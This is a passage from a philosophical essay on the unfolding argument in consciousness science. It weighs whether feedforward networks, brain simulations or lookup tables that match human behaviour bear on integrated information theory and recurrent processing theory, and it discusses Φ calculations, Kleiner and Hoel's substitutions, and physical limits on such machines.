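We therefore can't assume IIT implies that the patient doesn't hear consciously. That depends on whether, under the theory, the implant's units belong to the same conscious whole as the rest of her brain. A long chain of copies may form too weak a link to be included, but someone would have to calculate this for the particular implant. The example is also a weaker objection to recurrent processing theory than it seems. If signals from higher areas still return to the implant and interact with the activity there, a supporter of the theory could accept that the patient hears consciously without accepting that a feedforward system is conscious.

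The builder could remove the remaining loops by enlarging the implant to include the attention areas, then the areas that exchange signals with those, and so on. This would give a clearer contrast with the original brain, but the implant's size and horizon would approach those of a whole unfolded brain. A small implant is more realistic but leaves many loops in place.

The outside loops also make approximate equivalents less reliable. Suppose an implant adds an error of 0.1% each time a signal passes through it, and the rest of the brain returns the accumulated error multiplied by 0.9. The total error never exceeds 1%. If the brain multiplies it by 1.1 instead, the error exceeds 100% after 50 passes, or one second at 20 milliseconds per pass. A network can therefore copy an isolated area very accurately and still fail when connected to a brain. An exactly unrolled network does not have this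 problem within its horizon.

If the implant works, it shows that we cannot tell from a person's reports about sound whether certain loops in her auditory system are present. This matters for a theory on which those particular loops are necessary for conscious hearing. The implant doesn't show that a person could be conscious, or even talk, without any recurrence in her brain.

### A computer in place of an unfolded brain

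Herzog and colleagues offer a version of the argument that doesn't need a feedforward network. According to Usher and colleagues, this version replaces P2 with the claim that a computer simulation can behave the same way as the physical system it simulates. Herzog and colleagues imagine a serial computer, which carries out operations one at a time, simulating a person's brain and controlling a robot. Since the robot would pass or fail every test of consciousness exactly as the person would, they argue that we would have no reason to call one conscious and the other unconscious.

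The 2019 paper contained the beginnings of this idea. In it, Doerig and colleagues noted that Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory) and other universal computing systems can produce any input-output function, just as neural networks can.

A computer avoids the horizon because it can overwrite its own memory. It can follow the toggle indefinitely with a single bit. To simulate a brain, it stores the brain's present state, calculates the next state and writes the result over the old one, so simulating 80 years takes no more memory than simulating one second.

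The computer also handles learning without any special construction. Connection strengths are numbers in its memory, and the program updates them together with the neurons' activity. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs one four-byte number, the strengths take up about 400 terabytes, and the neurons' activity adds very little. A more detailed model would need more memory, but the total would still not grow with the length of the run.

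Speed replaces size as the main difficulty. If the program updates 10¹⁴ synapses every millisecond, it makes 10¹⁷ updates for each second of brain activity. A single processor that makes 10¹⁰ updates per second would take about 116 days to simulate that second. A serial machine fast enough to run in real time would run into physical limits, since light travels only about three nanometres in the time available for each update.

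A more efficient program could update a synapse only when an impulse reaches it. If neurons fire once per second on average, this would require about 10¹⁴ updates per simulated second, which would still take our processor nearly three hours. The robot would be too slow to answer a question in a normal conversation or press a button within a quarter of a second.

The programmer can avoid this problem by simulating the experiment as well as the brain. The arrows, the button and the person's body then all run at the same reduced speed as the simulated brain, and the simulated reaction times are correct. But this version has no robot that an experimenter could test alongside a person in a real laboratory.

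Alternatively, 10,000 processors could work in parallel. They would match the brain in raw calculation, but they would also have to exchange results quickly enough. Each processor would still simulate more than eight million neurons, one after another. If the engineers instead gave each neuron its own circuit, wired like the brain, they might lose the contrast with the brain that the argument needs. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as people.

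Precision is less of a problem. A standard 64-bit number stores about 16 significant digits, far more than stay stable in a neuron's voltage when there is noise, and the program can use random numbers to give each series of responses the right probability. The fine time steps that hearing requires are also less of a problem than in an unrolled network. Steps of 10 microseconds require 100 times as many calculations as one-millisecond steps, but no more memory to store the brain's state.

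The simulation must also include whatever physical details affect behaviour and start from the right state. Nobody knows how much detail is necessary or how to read the state of a living brain. An unrolled brain has the same problems, so the simulation version neither solves them nor makes them worse.

Usher and colleagues consider the simulation premise somewhat less controversial than P2, but think the argument is unsound in either form. They compare the simulation to Ned Block's thought experiment in which the people of China act as neurons and communicate by telephone. Block used it to cast doubt on functionalism, whereas the unfolding argument is supposed to favour functionalism.

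### Calculating Φ for a computer

The simulation version threatens IIT only if the theory treats the computer differently from the brain. IIT's supporters had committed to that difference long before 2022. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which criticises the theory on functionalist grounds, discusses Tononi and Koch's claim that a digitally simulated brain would not be conscious, even if the software reproduced the biophysics of its neurons and synapses.

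Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this kind of claim on systems small enough to analyse. They compared networks of on/off units with a basic stored-program computer built from the same kind of units. Because such a computer keeps its instructions in memory, it can simulate a different network without rewiring. The computer was functionally equivalent to each network it simulated.

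To calculate Φ for the computer, one treats its physical gates and memory elements as the units, not the variables in its program. One then scores every possible group of units. Under IIT, a group is a complex, meaning a conscious whole, only if it scores higher than every other group that overlaps with it. In version 4.0, the Φ of a complex is the total integrated information specified by its subsets of units and by the overlaps between their causes and effects.

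In one pair reported in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the simulated network had four units and a Φ of 391.25 ibits (the unit version 4.0 uses for this kind of information), while the computer had 117 units and a Φ below 6. The network's Φ is much larger than the fractions of a bit mentioned for other four-unit networks because it sums the contributions of many subsets and overlaps, while those figures measure only the effect of a single cut.

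A group of 117 units has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ subsets, too many to check individually. The theory allows some shortcuts, since any group scores zero if a one-way cut can divide it without making a difference. But no shortcut makes it possible to calculate Φ for a laptop, let alone for a machine that simulates a brain.

The result for larger computers is therefore an extrapolation. Findlay and colleagues support it by showing that their conclusion does not depend on what the simulated system does. They infer that a computer could simulate human behaviour without human experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". This inference is plausible if large computers resemble the small one in the relevant ways, but modern processors and parallel machines have more complicated wiring, so their Φ could differ.

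The simulation version of the argument requires two systems with the same function but very different values of Φ, and supporters of IIT have provided a small example. Both sides accept that such pairs exist. Findlay and colleagues conclude that function does not determine experience, while Herzog and colleagues conclude that no experiment based on reports or other external evidence can test IIT as a theory of consciousness.

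### What a simulated person would believe

Michel argues that the problem applies to beliefs and judgements as well as reports. He treats them as functional states, defined by what they do, so an unfolded person would share the original's beliefs about her own mind. He imagines a machine that randomly either unfolds a person's brain or leaves it alone. Either way, she comes out certain that she is conscious. According to IIT, she could be wrong, yet IIT takes as an axiom that each person can be immediately and absolutely certain of her own experience.

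If the machine unrolled her brain, she might find out later, because she would forget new events once they were older than the horizon. A computer simulation of her brain would keep its memories, so memory loss wouldn't reveal the replacement. Michel's puzzle is therefore harder for IIT if the machine replaces the brain with a computer that simulates it.

The puzzle depends on whether an unconscious system can have beliefs. A supporter of IIT could say that the computer only produces the words and behaviour that a belief would cause in a person. The supporter could also reply that people know their experiences directly, not through any function. Michel answers that an unconscious duplicate would be just as certain that it had such direct knowledge. His answer again assumes that the duplicate can be certain of anything, which the supporter denies.

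The simulation version is much weaker against recurrent processing theory. A computer isn't feedforward, since it uses its stored state to calculate the next one, and the simulated visual areas send signals back to one another within the program. If the theory requires only a recurrent algorithm, the simulated brain can count as conscious and the theory avoids the dilemma. If it requires physical loops between separate parts that correspond to brain areas, it probably excludes an ordinary computer and faces the same difficulty as IIT.

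The simulated person therefore matches a human being better than an unfolded one does, but is less useful for testing whether loops matter. She could behave as the human would for a lifetime, including in what she learned and later remembered. This would show that we can't use people's reports to tell a brain from a computer that, according to IIT, is almost entirely unconscious. But the computer differs from the brain in many ways besides its pattern of loops, so even if we somehow discovered that it was unconscious, we would not know which difference was responsible.

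## Whether practical impossibility defeats the argument

Premise P2 of Doerig and colleagues is that for any recurrent system "there exist feedforward systems" with the same input-output function. "Exist" can mean that a consistent definition picks out such systems, as in mathematics, or that someone could switch one on, as engineers usually mean when they say a machine exists. The limits on time, size and learning threaten the unfolding argument only if it requires something closer to the engineering sense.

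### Three meanings of "there exist"

The weakest reading of P2 requires only that someone can define the feedforward equivalent mathematically. The lookup table with an entry for every possible human life meets this requirement. A stronger reading requires that the laws of physics permit the equivalent and that there is enough matter and energy to make it. The strongest requires that people could build it. Hanson and Walker's two tollbooth circuits meet even this requirement, because they use ordinary electronic parts and would fit on a desk.

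On the mathematical reading, P2 is easy to defend for any network that runs in discrete steps for a fixed time, since unrolling it defines an equivalent feedforward network. P3 also holds, but only as the conditional claim that if such a network existed, it would give the same answers as the person. The argument needs a further premise to reach its conclusion, namely that a theory of consciousness has to hold for systems that could never exist. Without that premise, a supporter of recurrent processing theory can reply that there is no unfolded brain for the theory to be wrong about.

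Supporters of IIT can't avoid the question so easily, because they identify consciousness with integrated information. Philosophers generally think a true identity holds in every possible situation. If water is H₂O, then nothing without H₂O could have been water, even in a universe with different laws. IIT therefore has implications for an unfolded brain whether or not physics allows one. But chemists can't test whether water is H₂O in other universes either, and they accept that it is because the evidence in this one supports it. Anyone who relies on the mathematical reading still has to show that the evidence from real brains doesn't give IIT similar support.

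On the physical reading, P3 describes an experiment that someone could in principle carry out, and the theory implies something definite that the experiment couldn't check. The argument therefore doesn't need a premise about impossible systems. But P2 needs more support, because a theorem about networks doesn't show that a physical system can take the required form, run fast enough and start in the right state.

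This reading combines two obstacles that may not deserve equal weight. A machine that needs faster-than-light signals conflicts with the laws of physics, while one that needs more atoms than there are conflicts only with the amount of matter that happens to exist. It would be odd if a theory about brains became less scientific because the universe turned out to contain more matter, so a defender of the unfolding argument can reasonably care more about the first obstacle.

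If P2 means that we could build the equivalents, it is true for tollbooths but false for whole brains at present. Hanson and Walker gave both tollbooth circuits the same three bits of memory so that a difference in storage could not explain the difference in Φ. But a tollbooth, like the relay and loop robots, doesn't report anything. Extending the result to people therefore requires support for the further claim that Φ could vary without any change in behaviour in something that talks about its experiences.

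Hanson and Walker also suggest that evidence about consciousness could plausibly include low-level properties such as thermodynamic efficiency, which would make size relevant in a different way. An experimenter who accepted this could tell a brain from a much larger feedforward equivalent by measuring how much energy each uses, even if both answered every question alike. She would still need a reason to think that efficiency indicates consciousness. Measurements of people wouldn't settle this, since all people have recurrent brains.

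### An unfolded cortex that nobody has seen

Doerig and colleagues explain what they mean by existence when they compare their argument to the one about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as conscious people do but have no experiences. A critic can dismiss the zombie argument by denying that zombies are possible. Doerig and colleagues think nobody can dismiss theirs this way, because they regard the existence of unfolded systems as "a straightforward mathematical fact, and not a mere thought experiment".

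The comparison between an unfolded brain and a zombie is partly right. A zombie is usually supposed to be a physical duplicate of a conscious person, so anyone who thinks consciousness depends entirely on physical facts has to deny that zombies are possible. An unfolded brain differs physically from the original, so a critic who wants to rule it out has to name a particular limit it would break.

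A mathematical fact establishes only the weakest reading of P2. Doerig and colleagues are right that the failure to observe an unfolded cortex doesn't by itself count against their argument, since people have never built most of the machines they could build. The objections in this debate are stronger because they give reasons to think such a cortex couldn't exist. Doerig and colleagues respond with smaller cases, the Atari players and the sound-processing implant. These support something closer to the physical reading of P2 for some systems, but not for a feedforward system that reports everything a person can.

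### Which substitutes Kleiner and Hoel allow

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, define the substitutions that Hoel's later argument relies on. They start with a class P of all physical systems that could in principle have taken part in the experiment. The experimenter infers a system's experience from its reports, and the theory predicts an experience from data about the system's internal workings.

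Now take all the systems in P that could have produced one particular report. A substitution is a rule S that replaces each system in this group with a member of the same group. For at least one system p, the experiences that the theory predicts before and after the replacement must have nothing in common:

pred(obs(p)) ∩ pred(obs(S(p))) = ∅.

Here obs(p) stands for the datasets that measuring p could produce, and pred for the experiences that the theory predicts from them. Since p and S(p) give the same report, the experimenter infers the same experience for both. At least one of the theory's predictions must then disagree with her inference.

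This definition depends on how "in principle" is read. Kleiner and Hoel describe the result as guaranteeing "an actual physical system that falsifies the theory", which suggests the physical reading. They also distinguish data that could appear in the actual world from data that could appear in any possible world, and an experimental falsification concerns only the first kind. A network that exists only on paper therefore isn't a substitute under their definition.

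Their examples are less strict. They list neural networks, Turing machines and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, as real and viable, and say they have left aside less reasonable cases such as "astronomically-large look-up ledgers". But a Turing machine has unlimited memory, and AIXI relies on a calculation that no program can complete, so an experiment could use only approximations of either.

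In one respect, the definition requires much less than P2. For a theory to fail completely, every possible report must have a substitution, but different reports can have different ones. P2 requires a single feedforward system that matches the original on every input. Suppose the record of a masking trial contains only the sentence "I saw an arrow pointing left". If P includes tape recorders, a recorder playing that sentence is a substitute, and it is easy to build.

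The size of a substitute depends on how much behaviour an experimenter requires as evidence of experience, as well as on the size of the brain it replaces. A sensible experimenter would not infer an experience from a tape recorder. She would ask questions that the recording could not answer, and each answer she added to the record would give the substitute more to reproduce. A substitute that only has to reproduce one button press can be very small, but one that has to reproduce the behaviour of a whole life is subject to all the limits on unfolding.

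Kleiner and Hoel use two assumptions, rather than physics, to prove that P contains suitable substitutes. The first, which they call independence, is that the internal data can vary freely while the report stays the same. The second is that the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions. An objection from practical impossibility is therefore an objection to independence. If physical law allowed only recurrent systems to report as people do, the internal data could not vary freely, and the proof wouldn't apply.

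Hoel returned to this problem in 2026 and distinguished substitutes that are merely conceivable from those that someone could build. He gives several reasons why it might be impossible to build a substitute for a human brain. Its behaviour might depend on quantum processes, for example, and the no-cloning theorem implies that no device can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Or the brain might be computationally irreducible, so that the only way to find out what it will do is to go through every step. He doesn't claim that any of these possibilities is true.

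Hoel uses "constructible" mainly to mean that there is a known procedure, as there is for turning a language model into a lookup table. But the table for a model that chooses from 50,000 words and word fragments, and reads up to 1,000 of them, needs about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ entries. Hoel suggests that present technology might be enough to build the table for some very small model. For a large model, the procedure is still known, but a universe like ours doesn't contain enough material to carry it out.

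He also leaves some room for the mathematical reading. He says a static system that contains every possible history is physically impossible but "still potentially relevant to reasoning about falsification". His reason for rejecting it as a substitute for a learner is instead that it receives the learner's history as an additional input.

### Laws and impossible counterexamples

Defenders of causal-structure theories could rely more on physical impossibility than Hoel does. They could argue that a scientific law describes what can happen, so a system that the laws of nature rule out can't refute it. For example, a solid ball of pure uranium-235 a mile wide is easy to define, but nobody thinks it is a problem for nuclear physics, because a chain reaction would destroy it long before anyone finished assembling it. About 50 kilograms in one piece is enough to cause such a reaction.

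The laws of nature may not allow an unfolded brain, meaning a feedforward system with a person's full range of reports. If they don't, a theory that requires recurrence for consciousness isn't wrong about any such system, because there aren't any. This answers the charge that unfolding has already refuted the theory.

The theory also withstands the charge of being untestable better than one might expect. Kleiner and Hoel call a theory unfalsifiable if its internal data follow from the reports by definition, in every possible world. If the link holds only because of physical law, researchers could have examined a machine that produces reports and found no loops. The theory would then fall between Kleiner and Hoel's two problem cases, in what Hoel later named lenient dependency.

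However, passing this test wouldn't show that loops produce consciousness. Suppose one researcher thinks people are conscious because of their recurrent wiring, and another thinks they are conscious because of what the wiring allows them to do. If it is physically impossible to do those things without the wiring, every person they examine will fit both views. They would disagree about a simple device with loops, such as the loop robot, but they couldn't find out who is right by examining it.

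Nuclear physicists can measure how neutrons behave in one kilogram of uranium, then in two, and work out what would happen in a larger piece. To extrapolate in the same way, consciousness researchers would need to remove loops a few at a time while keeping the person's behaviour the same. If this is physically possible, then partial equivalents exist and the unfolding argument can use them. If it is impossible, two researchers who disagree have no way to settle their disagreement.

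The reply would also weaken IIT's claim from an identity between consciousness and integrated information to a law about which systems are conscious in our universe. And the reply would not apply to computer simulations of the brain, if those turn out to be physically possible.

### Testing theories only on humans

Usher and colleagues defend causal-structure theories without relying on physical impossibility. They argue that reports are good evidence of experience only if the path from experience to report is intact, there is no reason to suspect lying, and the system resembles us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. A feedforward robot fails the last condition. They conclude that researchers should build and test theories on humans, and should not reject a theory because of what it implies about very different systems.

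One option they describe is a "humility principle", under which researchers would for now say nothing about whether such systems are conscious. Even if someone built a feedforward brain that could answer questions, it would then not count against IIT. This position does not depend on which of the three readings of P2 one adopts.

Usher and colleagues also propose an experiment in which researchers would use magnetic pulses to disrupt recurrent processing in some part of the brain, on themselves or on volunteers, and see whether the experience changed. A change would support the view that recurrence is necessary for human consciousness.

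They anticipate the reply that the experimenters should replace the loops with a feedforward circuit that does the same job, instead of just disrupting them. They answer that this matters only for a theory of consciousness in general. They also say their test isn't meant to decide between functionalism and a theory that identifies consciousness with a brain mechanism, since they expect disrupting the mechanism to disrupt its functions too. This makes the proposal reasonable but quite limited. Doerig and colleagues would expect a positive result, because in a human brain the loops carry out these functions.

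Kleiner and Hoel object to any rule that only human reports count. If an animal behaved as though it were in severe pain, and a theory implied that it felt nothing, the rule would require researchers to believe the theory. Kleiner and Hoel cite octopuses and their relatives, since consciousness researchers already study these animals even though their nervous systems are very different from ours. The objection is less of a problem for Usher and colleagues, who allow that the science may cover animals with brains like ours, though presumably not octopuses.

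Kleiner and Hoel's other objection is harder to avoid. They think substitution may be possible within human brains, particularly when researchers intervene on them. If a magnetic pulse changed a brain's internal data enough to change a theory's prediction without changing the person's reports, the original problem would return even without robots.

Hoel adds that it is unclear where an experiment ends and a substitution begins. The patient with the sound-processing implant is a good example. She is human, can talk, and still has most of her original brain, but surgeons have replaced the part that the theory is about. Usher and colleagues can't easily dismiss her case, because they suggest that researchers could test their ideas about unfamiliar systems by implanting similar structures in human brains. It then matters again whether her implant is physically possible.

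### Blockhead and the limits of memory

Philosophers have had a similar argument about Blockhead, Ned Block's look-up robot. Block described it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to attack the view that intelligence is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. Its programmers store every sensible conversation of some fixed length, such as an hour. Each time the other person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and gives the next line. Block thought the machine obviously had no intelligence of its own, although it behaved just like an intelligent person.

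The usual objection is that the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length. If each additional character of English roughly doubles the number of sensible continuations, an hour's conversation of 12,000 characters has about 10³⁶⁰⁰ versions. Block replied that this doesn't matter because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a single coherent counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could ever build it.

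*There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, defends the Turing test as a way to detect intelligence, not as a definition of it. For that purpose, he argued, it matters whether the laws of nature permit a memorising machine. He calculated how long a conversation such a machine could sustain, first from the age of the universe and then from the time signals need to travel. The limit was too short for the machine to get through anything worth calling a Turing test.

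The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, or 2²⁶⁶. In a simplified calculation with one atom per conversation, the machine runs out of storage after 266 characters, about fifty words. If it has to reply within a second, it can use only atoms within 150,000 kilometres, since a signal has to reach them and come back. A ball of solid matter with that radius has about 10⁵⁴ atoms, enough for 180 characters. Allowing two seconds gives the ball eight times the volume, which adds only three characters.

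The unfolding argument resembles Shieber's side of this dispute more than Block's, because it is about what experiments can show. Block could ignore physical limits because he was attacking a definition. Doerig and colleagues want to show that no evidence could support a theory, so they can't use his reply without explaining how a physically impossible system affects the evidence we have.

Shieber's numbers apply to any feedforward equivalent that consists of a single lookup table, but not to an unrolled network, whose size grows in proportion to time. Even the cube for a network unrolled over a lifetime would be only about 1.5 kilometres wide. Light would cross it in about five microseconds, far less than the one-millisecond time step.

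More fundamentally, the two sides gain different things by excluding the machine. Nearly everyone agrees that a lookup table isn't intelligent, so the only worry about the Turing test is that a table might pass it. Once Shieber has shown that no table could pass, passing the test is good evidence of intelligence again.

The two sides disagree about whether an unfolded brain would be conscious. Suppose physics ruled out every feedforward system that talks as people do. A researcher who heard a stranger describe the sound of rain could then be confident that the stranger's brain had loops, because talking that way would require them. She still wouldn't know whether consciously hearing the rain requires loops for any reason other than their role in talking.
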